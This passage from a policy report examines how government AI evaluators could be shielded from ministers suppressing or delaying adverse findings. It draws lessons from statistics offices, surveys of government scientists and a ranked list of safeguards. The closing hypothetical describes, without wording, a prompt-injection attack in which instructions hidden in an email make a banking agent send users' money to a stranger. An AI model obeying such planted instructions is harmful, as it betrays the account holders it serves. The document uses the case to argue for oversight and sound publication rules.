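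American government departments have the same arrangement under the Trust Regulation. The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the Education Department, lists among its protections the right to decide the content and timing of its releases without the department's review or approval. In March 2025 the department dismissed nearly all of the center's roughly 100 staff, which left the right in place but few people to use it.

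### Two sets of rules in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department houses the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the US AI evaluator. On 30 April 2025 the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that the American economy had shrunk in the first quarter, which covered most of Trump's first hundred days back in office. The figure would have been very unwelcome to the commerce secretary, but the bureau published it on the scheduled day.

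None of the rules behind that release applies to the AI centre. The Department of Commerce's *DAO 216-19* (2012), the internal order that applies Directives 3 and 4, covers "statistical agencies within the Department". The AI centre's parent agency, NIST, is not among the 16 recognised statistical agencies. When OMB drafted Directive 4, two commenters asked for rules covering all federal statistics, whoever produced them. OMB declined, arguing that administrative and regulatory agencies raised issues beyond the directive's scope.

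OMB could recognise more agencies, but the centre would be an odd fit. A recognised agency must work mainly for statistical purposes, which the regulation defines as describing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. A report that names a developer whose safeguards failed falls outside that definition because it identifies an organisation. The centre could perhaps publish pooled results as statistics, but then it could not tell customers which product was unsafe.

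The Census Bureau's director also has modest protection against removal, since the president must give Congress written reasons 60 days beforehand. The centre's head has no such protection. The centre lost two heads in about three months in 2026, and no one had to explain the departures to Congress.

British law is less clear. The 2007 Act counts statistics from any government department as official statistics, which on a generous reading could include some of the UK institute's figures. But the legal duty to follow the Code covers only statistics that the regulator has accredited, and an evaluation of one company's model looks more like research than statistics.

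### What happened when Britain ended early access

Until mid-2017, ministers, advisers and officials could see figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) a day before the public. Ten or 11 people saw GDP figures early between 2006 and 2009, and about 50 did by 2015 to 2017. Some other figures went to more than 100 people. Statisticians had complained for years about the risk of leaks. The National Statistician, John Pullinger, ended routine early access at the ONS on 1 July 2017, and the Bank of England did the same for its own figures later that month. The ONS change gave economists an unusual chance to study the effects of early access.

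In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) examined the pound's futures price against the dollar at five-minute intervals from January 2012 to December 2019. For each economic figure, they calculated the surprise, which is the gap between the published number and the median forecast of professional economists. The pound shouldn't drift in the direction of the surprise before the release unless some traders already know the figure and buy before good news or sell before bad.

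Of the ten British series studied, six moved the pound, and four of those came from the ONS. For three of the four (consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production), the pound began to move in the direction the figures implied about 30 minutes before publication. On average, 42% of the total price movement had already happened by the time of release. A typical surprise in retail sales, for example, moved the pound by about 0.22%, of which 0.10% came early. The pound did not drift before the other two series that moved it, which were business surveys from a private company that gave officials no early access.

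After July 2017, the pound's drift before release shrank by about 94%. Its reaction at the moment of release grew by 32%, as one would expect if the news was no longer reaching the market early.

| Measure | Before July 2017 | After July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Early share of the price movement, for the three series with a drift | 42% on average | Not calculated separately |
| Early drift, for the four ONS series together | Baseline | About 94% smaller |
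| Reaction at release, for the four ONS series together | Baseline | 32% larger |
| Reaction at release, for the two private surveys | Baseline | Smaller |

Ending officials' access should not have affected traders' ability to predict the figures from satellite images or clever forecasting, so such predictions probably don't explain the change. Kurov and colleagues also found that the Brexit referendum didn't explain it. The market's reaction to American figures fell by about 60% over the same period, so a general rise in traders' interest in economic news can't explain the larger British reaction.

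The evidence has some gaps. Kurov and colleagues had only about 30 releases of each series after the change, so they pooled the series. They can't prove that anyone leaked the figures, or identify who did. GDP showed no significant drift, although dozens of people saw it early. Sancetta also had some stake in the result. A case study in REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits journalists' use of Sancetta's method with prompting the British change.

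The study measured leaks to traders, not political interference, so it can't show whether ministers ever used their early access to soften a figure. The figures were already final when ministers saw them, and the publication dates were public. Early access gave ministers a day to prepare their reply. Everyone on the access lists had a duty to keep the figures secret, but it seems that somebody leaked them. Cutting the lists to almost nobody worked after secrecy rules had failed.

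The change was only partial. The ONS can still make exceptions, such as for a few people at the Bank of England who have to set interest rates just before a release. The 2008 order still allows other ministries to show their figures to ministers a day early.

### Argentina: false figures, on time

Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, was part of the economy ministry. In January 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, after she had resisted pressure from the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno. His demands included the names of the shops her staff surveyed. For most of the next nine years, official inflation figures were far too low. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the web and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. The low figures saved the government money, because it paid interest on some of its debt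 in line with official inflation.

Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, kept publishing an inflation figure every month. A release calendar can prevent a figure from being withheld, but it can't prevent a false one from being published. The professional head's authority over methods should have prevented that, but it failed, and Argentina had no outside regulator to object on the statisticians' behalf.

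Credible figures still came from outside the national government. Some provinces kept their own price indexes, and private economists published estimates. In 2011 the government began to fine the economists. Opposition members of Congress, whom it could not fine, then published an average of the private estimates each month. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, the first time it had censured any country over its data. It lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index. Outsiders could challenge the official figures because anyone can record prices in shops.

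### Greece: the right figure, and a conviction

Andreas Georgiou left the International Monetary Fund in 2010 to run Greece's statistics office, which had just become independent of the finance ministry after years of misreported deficits. That November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from an estimate of 13.6% in April. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted his figures without reservations, something it had often refused to do with earlier Greek figures.

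Greek prosecutors accused Georgiou of exaggerating the deficit and so helping foreign lenders impose harsh terms. Courts cleared him of that, but only after prosecutors and judges had reopened the case several times over a period of years. Separately, in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without letting his office's board vote on them. The European code of practice gives that decision to the head of the office alone. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

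The honest figure was published and stood because Eurostat defended it, but nobody protected the official who released it. When a statute gives one official sole authority over release, an angry government knows exactly whom to prosecute, and the next official will be aware of that risk.

### The United States: a dismissal and its sequel

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its May and June figures by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* records that he wrote that the numbers were "rigged". He gave no evidence. Such revisions are normal, because some employers return their survey forms late.

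Tenure gave McEntarfer no protection from dismissal, because the law sets the commissioner's term at four years "unless sooner removed". The release calendar and the career staff continued to protect the figures. Mutikani found no evidence of manipulation since then, and the bureau has still reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran.

Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, to replace McEntarfer. The White House withdrew the nomination after some Republican senators objected. On 7 August 2026, a few hours after the bureau published its latest large revisions, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015. At his hearing he promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance. He is the only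 political appointee there, so he would have few allies to help him alter a figure if he wanted to.

The gradual loss of staff and data may turn out to be more damaging. By the start of 2026 more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant. It had cut the number of prices it collects and had stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reported similar losses at the Census Bureau. All this happened without anyone having to suppress a figure, and most of the cuts were unrelated to any particular figure. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that the plan will include statisticians. Career staff with less protection would be less able to do what they did in August 2025.

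Firing the commissioner may have been expensive for the government too. *Trump fired the BLS chief last year over 'rigged' data claims* (Zeballos-Roig) reports that four economists put the cost to the American economy at $20 billion, because the uncertainty led businesses to delay investment. That figure can only be rough, since businesses had many other reasons to be uncertain in August 2025.

### Ending the hunger report

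For about thirty years the US Agriculture Department had measured how many households struggled to afford enough food. Its Economic Research Service, one of the 16 recognised statistical agencies, wrote an annual report from a Census Bureau survey. In September 2025, two months after Congress cut food aid, the department announced it would end the series, which it called redundant, costly and politicised.

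The last report, with figures for 2024, came out at the end of December 2025. It showed that 13.7% of households had been short of food at some point in the year, slightly more than in 2023. The department published this finished result but made sure there would be no later ones to compare with it, so nobody could use the series to measure the effects of the cuts to food aid.

Under the Trust Regulation, the Economic Research Service decided what to publish. The department announced the end of the series anyway, and no inspector general was yet due to check. Independence over release doesn't help much if the parent department can stop paying for the survey. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, from November 2026, argues that cuts to data collection and staff could hide the harm from cuts to food aid and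 health coverage. The think tank opposes the benefit cuts, but supporters who wanted to show that the cuts had worked would need the data too.

A series can also be delayed repeatedly and then dropped without an announcement. The Energy Information Administration last published its report on oil storage capacity in May 2024. Its website listed the next release for 30 May 2025, then for 30 June, then for summer 2026, and in February 2026 the agency replaced the date with the word "Discontinued", according to dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*. Few people would suspect a political motive for dropping figures on oil storage, and the agency had lost many staff. But because it had published each date, outsiders could at least see the delays.

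### Regular figures and irregular tests

Much of the protection for official statistics comes from their regular schedule. People expect a jobs figure every month, whereas an evaluator tests a model when a developer has one ready. The Trust Regulation covers irregular products by requiring an agency to post the release date as soon as it has set one, but this still leaves someone free not to set a date.

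Outsiders can also check a statistic against other evidence. Argentines had supermarket prices, and American economists have private payroll data. Outsiders have no similar evidence for checking a test of an unreleased model, so a false result could go undetected for much longer.

Statisticians, like AI evaluators, depend on cooperation, and independence helps them get it. Households and firms answer surveys more readily if they trust the office to keep their answers from politicians and never identify them. Independence could instead reduce an AI evaluator's access, because a developer that agrees to a test knows that an independent evaluator might name it.

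The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI evaluator's findings can contain hazardous detail. Directive 4 has an exception for urgent health or safety information, which lets an agency warn the people who need it most before it tells the public. The agency must report each use of the exception to OMB within 30 days. Warning a developer about a broken safeguard before publishing would be similar. But the exception is meant to get information out faster, and it doesn't cover findings that might be too dangerous to publish at all. The head of an AI evaluator with sole authority over release would regularly have to judge whether a finding could help someone build a weapon, which a chief statistician doesn't have to consider when releasing the unemployment rate. Ministers have a stronger claim to a say in that judgement than they ever had in the release of unemployment figures.

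## Surveys of government scientists about suppressed findings

In two surveys of health researchers, about one in five said a government or other funder had tried to delay, change or block their findings. An inquiry, a journalist or a court exposed the disputes over beef, chicken and inflation figures. Surveys can also cover cases that nobody exposed, but their results depend on who replies and what each person counts as interference.

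### How many researchers report interference

In August 2006, Yazahmeidi and Holman surveyed 302 public health academics at 17 Australian universities. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) reports that 64 of them (21%) said a government had suppressed their own research. The government agency involved had usually supplied data or funding with conditions attached, or had its own staff on the research team. The agency succeeded in 87% of instances. Nearly half of the affected researchers thought officials had objected because the work exposed failings in health services.

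Some agencies acquire the power to suppress findings without much thought. *Suppression clauses in university health research*, a case study of one Australian contract, describes terms that would have let a government agency ban publication and shut the project down without explanation. The agency said the clauses had been left in from an earlier template, and dropped them after long negotiations. The researchers believed their university would probably have signed the contract with the clauses included.

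*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers about 208 published trials, asking each researcher about one trial. The trials tested ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Half of the researchers replied, and 18 of the 98 who answered the relevant questions reported at least one of seven kinds of interference. That is a high rate for a single project, since the Australian academics were looking back over five and a half years. It also leaves out any trial that a funder kept entirely from publication, because the survey found researchers through published papers.

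Interference was most common, at 28%, when the funder was a government body whose main work was not research, such as a health department. The rate was 19% for dedicated government research funders. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but an AI evaluator's parent department is also a body whose main work is not research.

Government scientists may be less free than academics to share their findings. McCrabb and colleagues report that when Driscoll and colleagues surveyed Australian ecologists in 2018 and 2019, 34% of those in government reported suppression, compared with 5% of those in universities. Driscoll's team wrote in The Conversation that they recruited partly through advertising, so people who had experienced suppression may have been more likely to respond.

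The largest surveys of government employees come from two organisations with a stake in the subject: the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the union for most Canadian federal scientists, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The Canadian figures below come from PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013), and the American figures come from *Getting Science Back on Track* (Desikan and Carter, 2023).

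| Who took part | Replies | What they were asked about | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian public health academics, 2006 | 302 (46%) | Government suppression of their own research | 21% |
| Authors of health trials published 2007–2016 | 104 of 208 (50%) | Any of seven kinds of interference with one trial | 18% |
| Canadian federal scientists, 2013 | 4,069 of 15,398 (26%) | Requests, often or sometimes, to omit or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |
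| Scientists at six US agencies, 2022 | 1,828 of 46,616 (4%) | Requests to omit politically contentious words | 26% |

The similar percentages are partly a coincidence, because the questions differ so much. Another 19% of the Canadians said they had "rarely" received such requests, and counting them would raise the Canadian figure to 43%.

### Delay, changed wording and self-censorship

Researchers seldom report being ordered to falsify a result. In the Australian survey, two-thirds of the events involved toning down results, or delaying or prohibiting publication. Nine of the trial authors said a funder had been reluctant to publish unfavourable results, six said a funder had asked them to change their conclusions, and five said a funder had delayed the findings until a better moment. Only two reported demands to change the methods or analysis.

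In the American survey, 16% of scientists said they had been told to avoid a contentious topic, and 23% said they had avoided such topics or terms without being told. The Conversation reported a similar result from 741 Canadian environmental researchers in government, universities and industry. Almost half limited what they told the public and policymakers because they feared a backlash or damage to their careers.

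Self-censorship is especially hard to detect from outside because it leaves no rejected draft for a journalist to obtain. Managers can also avoid leaving a record. One Canadian scientist told PIPSC in 2013 that staff had received instructions about delayed climate data "off the record", because an email could have been released through an access-to-information request.

### What Canada's right to speak changed

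Under Stephen Harper's government, Canadian federal scientists often needed clearance from press officers before giving interviews. In November 2015 Justin Trudeau's new government declared them free to talk to the media about their work. A year later PIPSC reached tentative collective agreements that recognised a right to speak, and in mid-2017 it repeated its survey. According to PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*, 3,025 of 16,377 scientists (18.5%) replied.

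| What scientists reported | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| They could not warn the public of a harmful decision without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% | 73% |
| Managers or press officers had stopped them answering a question | 37%, over five years | 20%, since 2015 |
| They knew of cases in which their department had withheld information and so misled people | 48%, at any time | 29%, since 2015 |

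The first row is good evidence that scientists felt freer. The third is much weaker evidence, because the later question covered only about 20 months rather than five years. If every scientist ran the same steady risk of being stopped, 37% over five years would correspond to about 14% over 20 months, which is less than the 20% who reported it in 2017. But managers probably stop the same people repeatedly, which would raise the expected 20-month figure, so there may still have been some improvement.

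It is also hard to separate the effects of the new right from those of the new government. The collective agreements were only about six months old, and some managers ignored the change. One scientist described a director "who seems to not have gotten the memo".

PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada's future* adds surveys from 2021 and 2024. The share of scientists whom political staff had asked to alter or omit findings fell from 15% in 2013 to 5% in 2017, then rose to 8% in 2024. The share asked by managers or supervisors fell from 22% in 2013 to 13% in 2017 and was still 13% in 2024, even though most of the 25 departments and agencies required to adopt a scientific integrity policy had done so by 2022.

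Most likely, new political leaders quickly reduced the pressure their own staff put on scientists, and written rights did little more to restrain managers. But a right to discuss one's work with a reporter doesn't include a right to decide what an official report says, so an AI evaluator's staff could have the first right and still be unable to publish an adverse finding under the evaluator's name.

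Enforcement was also weak. According to the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), fewer than a third of departments properly funded an officer to handle complaints about scientific integrity. Some rulings that agreed transparency was needed were marked as not for release.

### American scientists under changing presidents

In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Union of Concerned Scientists sent its survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020, *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*). On average across the agencies, 50% of respondents said that political interests hindered science-based decisions, according to SEJ's *Federal Agencies*. In 2022, under President Biden, the figure was 35%, though that survey covered only six agencies.

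Morale and training on scientific integrity had improved by 2022, but about as many scientists as in 2018 said they had been told to leave out contentious words. Similarly, in Canada, a friendlier government changed the working atmosphere more than it changed the editing of scientists' work.

Scientists may also not know their rights. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration lets its scientists speak to the media without approval, but only 34% of those who responded to a 2022 survey said they could. Testers at the US AI centre, which is also part of the Commerce Department, might likewise not know about the department's protections for research.

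Evidence from Trump's second term is thinner. In 2025, the Wildlife Society and 13 other scientific groups sent a survey to tens of thousands of ecologists and marine scientists and received nearly 1,400 replies. About 48% mentioned being silenced, including pressure to avoid terms such as "climate change". The respondents included academics and nonprofit staff, so the figure doesn't show what share of government scientists were silenced. The Wildlife Society acknowledged that the people most hurt by the new policies may have been more likely to reply, and that government employees may have stayed silent out of fear.

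Another survey of academics, carried by 560 The Answer, covered 280 scientists at 131 American universities. It included questions about self-censorship, but most of its results are about funding and working conditions.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *One Year in, the Anti-Science Agenda of the Trump Administration Is Evident* (2026) lists 562 "attacks on science" between January 2025 and early March 2026. The group had counted 206 in all of Trump's first term. Its list includes funding decisions and changes to regulations as well as suppressed research, so the increase doesn't measure how much more often officials withheld findings.

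### Sedley's inquiry into British research

The charity Sense about Science asked Stephen Sedley, a former appeal court judge, to examine how long British departments took to publish research they had commissioned from outsiders. In *Missing Evidence*, Sedley (2016) found that many departments could not say what they had commissioned or published.

Sedley's inquiry used freedom of information requests to ask 24 departments and two agencies for lists of their studies. Four departments and both agencies supplied full lists. Ten departments replied that finding the information would take too much time or money. Among them were the business department and the Cabinet Office, which took over the UK AI institute when the government broke up DSIT in July 2026. Both said their records were scattered across many files. Sedley warned of "ghost research", unpublished studies that disappear when the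 only officials who know about them change jobs.

Sedley found no recent case in which officials had suppressed a study indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed some. The most troublesome reason was that they wanted to time publication around policy announcements. Departments also disagreed about which work counted as research and how to handle peer review. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told him that officials had held back a 200-page report on mental health because two of its pages linked depression to the recession. A major speech on the economy was due at the time.

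Peer review can be a convenient explanation for delay. The environment department took eight months to publish a study of food banks and told the press that the work needed quality checks. The researchers said that the first review was positive and that officials then raised worries about policy. The published study contradicted a minister who had denied that benefit changes were driving people to food banks. In another case, the Home Office published an awkward analysis of immigration and jobs two days after the BBC reported that Downing Street was blocking it.

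Rutter's *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* interprets the inquiry's findings as evidence of disorganisation. Sedley thought that most outside studies probably appeared without undue delay, and he chose his nine cases largely from press reports, so they don't show how common political delay is. But disorganisation makes political delay easier, because nobody can tell whether officials are holding a study back or have lost it.

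The economist Jonathan Portes warned Sedley that ministers who could not delay research would commission less of it. Sedley replied that departments with public registers of research were among the most active in commissioning it. That is reassuring, though those departments may have started registers because they already commissioned a lot of research.

When the House of Lords raised the report a year later, the government did not commit to a central register. In Hansard's *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017), Lord Young answered that departments could already publish research on the government's website, GOV.UK. But one of Sedley's anonymous witnesses had advised anyone who wanted "to find out what government is doing" to "Google it."

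Sedley left out research that civil servants do themselves, because there was too much of it and it was often mixed with confidential advice to ministers. Civil servants do most of the AI institute's testing themselves, so even a register based on his model might not have covered it.

### How far to trust the percentages

McCrabb and colleagues calculated how much missing replies could have skewed their result. The true rate would be 9% if none of the authors who did not reply had experienced interference, and 59% if all of them had. The same calculation gives a range of roughly 6% to 80% for the Canadian 24%, and 1% to 97% for the American 26%. PIPSC's published margin of error for 2013, 1.6 percentage points, accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for people's reasons for replying.

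Differences in who replied could bias the results in either direction. People with a grievance have more reason to fill in a questionnaire, and frightened people have less. The American survey may have discouraged frightened people because it went to work email addresses with a unique code for each person. In the trial survey, authors who didn't reply were more likely than those who did to have had money from a government body outside research, and authors with that kind of funding reported the highest rate of interference.

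Changes between surveys are more reliable than single figures if similar people reply each time. It is doubtful that this happened in Canada, where the response rate fell between 2013 and 2017. Some of the angriest scientists may have lost interest in replying once the government changed.

Respondents also report what they believe happened, so a scientist may report political interference when a manager deleted an overconfident sentence to correct it. Questions about whether people "know of" a case make the problem look bigger, since thousands of employees can know about the same one. PIPSC also overstates one of its results. It says managers pressured twice as many scientists in 2024 as any outside group did, but its figures are 261 for managers and 210 for business.

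Surveys miss interference that respondents never learn about. A vet who had not heard of BSE in early 1987 could not have reported that the ministry was keeping it secret. Surveys of current staff also miss people who have lost their jobs, as two heads of the US AI centre did in 2026.

### A survey that AI evaluators' staff could answer

None of these surveys gives separate results for AI evaluators. In 2026, anonymous officials told reporters about particular events at the American centre, but their accounts cannot show how often testers face interference.

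A better survey would ask about specific tests instead of general impressions. Each tester could describe the last favourable result and the last adverse one they worked on, including whether a draft existed, who asked for changes and why, and how long publication took. Testers could answer without revealing what the model did. The reasons for changes matter because scientists accept some secrecy. In a 2013 Canadian survey, 61% thought the public should usually see government findings, but with restrictions in certain cases, such as national security.

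If adverse results took longer to publish than favourable ones, that would suggest suppression but not prove it, because adverse results are also more likely to contain working attacks. Comparing adverse results about domestic and foreign developers would be more revealing, if the hazards were similar and the models equally available to the public.

Anonymity would be difficult in such small organisations. A university could run the survey across several countries, include former staff and use private email addresses. It could also ask each person to toss a coin in secret, answer "yes" if it landed heads, and tell the truth if it landed tails, so that no single "yes" would incriminate anyone. If 60 out of 100 people said yes, about 50 would have done so because of the coin. The other 10 would come from the roughly 50 people who told the truth, which suggests that about 20% had experienced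 interference. With only 100 replies, however, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way.

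## Which safeguards keep adverse results publishable

The two safeguards with the best record in other fields are giving the evaluator's head sole authority over release and publicly announcing tests and release dates. Neither is enough alone, because the head can become afraid to publish or lose their job, and a public list can show that a result is missing but can't force its release. The other nine safeguards mostly address these weaknesses, though some have serious drawbacks.

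### Authority to publish and a duty to publish

Under sole authority, a law gives the evaluator's head alone the power to decide whether, when and in what words to publish a finding, with no say for ministers, the parent department or its press office. Statisticians have the longest experience of this arrangement and have used it inside government departments to publish figures that were awkward for ministers.

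A minister who can't edit a report can still replace the head, cut the budget or ask for a favour. The head may also give way without being ordered to, as the Food Standards Agency's board did for several weeks in 2014. The main drawback is that one official has to judge, perhaps in a hurry, whether a finding could help someone build a weapon. Most governments would want a veto over such findings. A veto would do less damage if the minister had to sign and date it and report it to the legislature.

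A legal duty to publish is a stronger safeguard because it binds the evaluator's head as well as the minister. If an AI evaluator had the same duty to publish its conclusions as the European Food Safety Authority, it would have to report, for example, that a model's safeguards failed in 40 of 50 attempts, but it could leave out the prompts that broke them.

A legal duty to publish doesn't always lead to publication. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. In 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 such trials and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Regulators had not yet fined anyone. An AI evaluator could also evade the duty by never calling a draft finished, so the deadline should run from the last day of testing. But a strict duty may push officials towards informal checks that leave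 no report, and some weak early results will come out before anyone has repeated them.

### Making a missing report visible

A public register of tests makes it harder to suppress a result by hiding that the test took place. The evaluator records the model, the start date and the planned release date before it knows the result. Release calendars serve the same purpose for official statistics, and European law has a similar rule for pesticide studies. No AI evaluator keeps a public register, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work.

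Developers would object that an entry could reveal an unannounced product. To avoid this, the evaluator could give a sealed entry to a public auditor on the first day of testing, and the auditor could publish it when the model launches, or after six months if it has not launched by then. Each round of tests would need its own entry. Officials might still leave a test off the register by calling it exploratory. A rule covering every use of a model supplied by its developer would make that harder. The register would cost very little to run.

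Without a deadline, a security reviewer can delay a report indefinitely. A better rule would give the reviewer perhaps ten working days, require a written reason for each cut, and allow no objections after the deadline. The British and American evaluators published their joint report on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, so a short deadline is realistic for at least some models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would require a developer that removed passages from a published safety report to describe the kind of material it had cut, justify the cut in writing, and keep the removed text for five years. But the draft would let the US centre's director redact the centre's own periodic reports without meeting any of those conditions.

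There is little evidence for review deadlines and written reasons for cuts, and most of it comes from disclosure theory and studies of company forecasts. A reviewer could write "national security" beside every cut, so a person with security clearance who works outside the evaluator would need to check a sample. A rushed review could also let through a dangerous paragraph, which nobody can recall once it is public.

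A legislature can question the evaluator's head directly, in private if necessary, so the minister no longer controls what elected representatives hear. After the 1971 dispute over unemployment figures, Congress began holding monthly hearings. That was a stronger response than the letters Ted Budd and Ro Khanna wrote in 2026, because officials can ignore a letter more easily than a regular hearing. But members of the governing party may prefer not to ask questions, and those who attend a secret briefing can't repeat what they heard. Hearings can also draw the evaluator into party politics.

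### Limits on developers, and foreign partners

Developers should see a draft before publication because they can spot factual errors and trade secrets. But without limits, they can use the review to block publication. A fair rule would give developers a fixed number of days, restrict their requests to errors and trade secrets, and require that any reply be published beside the report.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has a similar rule. Airlines and manufacturers help its investigators establish the facts but take no part in the analysis or in writing the report. The board has the legal power to demand evidence, though, so a manufacturer can't avoid an investigation by refusing to help. An AI developer, by contrast, could accept a strict limit on its review of a report and then provide its next model too late for proper testing. Its engineers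 might also be less frank with testers who could quote them.

Joint publication with a foreign evaluator makes it harder for one government to suppress a result. Eurostat's support helped keep Greece's accurate deficit figure in place despite hostility at home. The protection is weaker if both evaluators depend on the same developer for access, or if one government can tell that developer to stop cooperating with the other, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026. A joint text also gives each partner a veto over the wording. It would be safer for evaluators to share their data and agree that either may publish alone, but they would then have to trust each other with secrets.

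### Jobs, money and location

A protected head serves a fixed term and can lose the job only for misconduct or incapacity. This makes it harder for a minister to threaten dismissal, though how much harder depends on the wording of the protection, as Erika McEntarfer's dismissal from the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed. A secure post also doesn't prevent a prosecution like Andreas Georgiou's in Greece.

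American courts may also limit the protection Congress can offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress could still try a weaker rule that requires written reasons for a dismissal, as it does for the head of the Census Bureau. A government could avoid either rule by leaving the post to an acting head, who has no term to protect. Strong protection also makes an incompetent head hard to remove.

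A multi-year budget stops a minister from retaliating against an adverse report by cutting the evaluator's funding the next year. The end of the American hunger survey shows how much a department can hide by ceasing to pay for data, but it doesn't show that multi-year budgets prevent this. In the United States, a bill that authorises five years of spending does not supply the money, because Congress normally has to appropriate it separately. The Great American AI Act draft would partly avoid this by letting the centre charge fees to large developers and spend them without further approval. The centre would then depend less on politicians and more on the companies it tests. Guaranteed funding also makes it harder to cut an evaluator that does poor work.

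When staff have a right to speak publicly, managers and press officers have less control over what they say. After Canada introduced such rights, scientists felt freer to talk to reporters, but managers kept asking for changes to findings. Ambitious staff may also keep quiet even if nobody warns them to. Staff who do speak could reveal a hazardous detail, or the public could mistake one tester's opinion for the evaluator's. A right to take complaints to an outside inspector with security clearance would reduce those risks.

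The evidence for moving the evaluator is weaker than the reform's popularity suggests. Britain's food agency did well outside the agriculture ministry, but Parliament gave it a right to publish at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered. The UK institute gained no right to publish when it moved to the Cabinet Office. A body outside government altogether would not be under ministers' orders, but it could lose the benefits of being close to government, above all developers' cooperation. Ministers could still choose its board or give part of its work to someone else.

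### A ranking of the eleven safeguards

This ranking is a judgement based on how much each safeguard would help an evaluator that depends on voluntary access and how well it has worked elsewhere. Evidence rated "strong" comes from other fields, because no government has properly tried these safeguards on an AI evaluator.

| Rank | Safeguard | Gatekeeper it weakens | Strength of evidence | Easiest way round it |
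|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sole authority of the evaluator's head over release | Minister, parent department and press office | Strong, from statistics offices | Replace or pressure the head |
| 2 | Register of tests with release dates | Anyone who relies on tests staying secret | Strong for release calendars, moderate for registers | Leave a test off the register |
| 3 | Legal duty to publish conclusions | Minister and evaluator's head | Moderate, from food safety and clinical trials | Never finish the report |
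| 4 | Security review with a deadline and written reasons | Security reviewer | Weak, mostly theory | Give the same vague reason each time |
| 5 | Limits on company review | Developer | Weak where testing is voluntary | Refuse or delay access to the next model |
| 6 | Protected appointment and dismissal | Minister | Mixed | Leave an acting head in charge |
| 7 | Oversight by a legislature | Minister | Moderate | Rely on party loyalty |
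| 8 | Multi-year budget | Minister and finance ministry | Weak | Withhold the yearly appropriation |
| 9 | Staff rights to speak | Managers and press officers | Moderate for how free staff feel, weak for what gets published | Encourage self-censorship |
| 10 | Joint publication with a foreign evaluator | A government acting alone | Weak, from a few cases | Persuade the partner to wait |
| 11 | Moving the evaluator | Parent department | Mixed | Choose a new parent with similar interests |

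If a law compelled developers to allow testing, moving the evaluator outside the ministry would rank several places higher among the safeguards, because an outside body would no longer need a ministry's help to get access to a model.

### A bad report before a trade summit

Suppose a country's largest AI developer is about to launch an agent that manages people's bank accounts. Government testers find that instructions hidden in an email make the agent send money to a stranger in 30 of 100 trials. They finish their draft report 20 days before a trade summit, where the prime minister plans to launch the product and announce a large export deal. The developer needs 15 days to fix the flaw.

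Suppose an evaluation unit with no statutory basis sends its parent department a draft report on a fault in an AI agent. An official suggests waiting until the developer fixes the fault, which is reasonable, and then waiting until after a summit so that the report can cover the new version. Nobody refuses to publish, but the fix works, the prime minister launches a safer product, and a month later the report seems out of date. The result appears the next winter only as part of a combined figure for several unnamed agents. Customers have avoided a loss, but they never learn how badly the first version failed, and other developers don't learn to check for the same fault.

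The unit's weakness matters more if the repair fails, because the department can let the launch go ahead while officials "continue to work with the company", and no outsider would know that a report exists.

Suppose the unit stays inside the ministry, but a statute gives its head sole authority over release. The developer and the security reviewer each have ten days to comment, and a register lists the report for release on day 16. The head shows the minister the final text on day 15. The next day the unit reports that the attack succeeded in 30 of 100 trials before the repair and 3 of 100 after it, and leaves out the wording of the attack. The prime minister faces awkward questions at the summit but can answer that the repair cut the attack's success rate.

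If the repair fails, the unit still publishes on day 16, and the developer has to decide whether to launch a product publicly known to be unsafe. The minister could telephone the head of the unit and ask for another week. The statute doesn't guarantee that the head will refuse, but it makes agreeing harder to hide, because the register would show the missed date and a legislative committee could ask for the reason.

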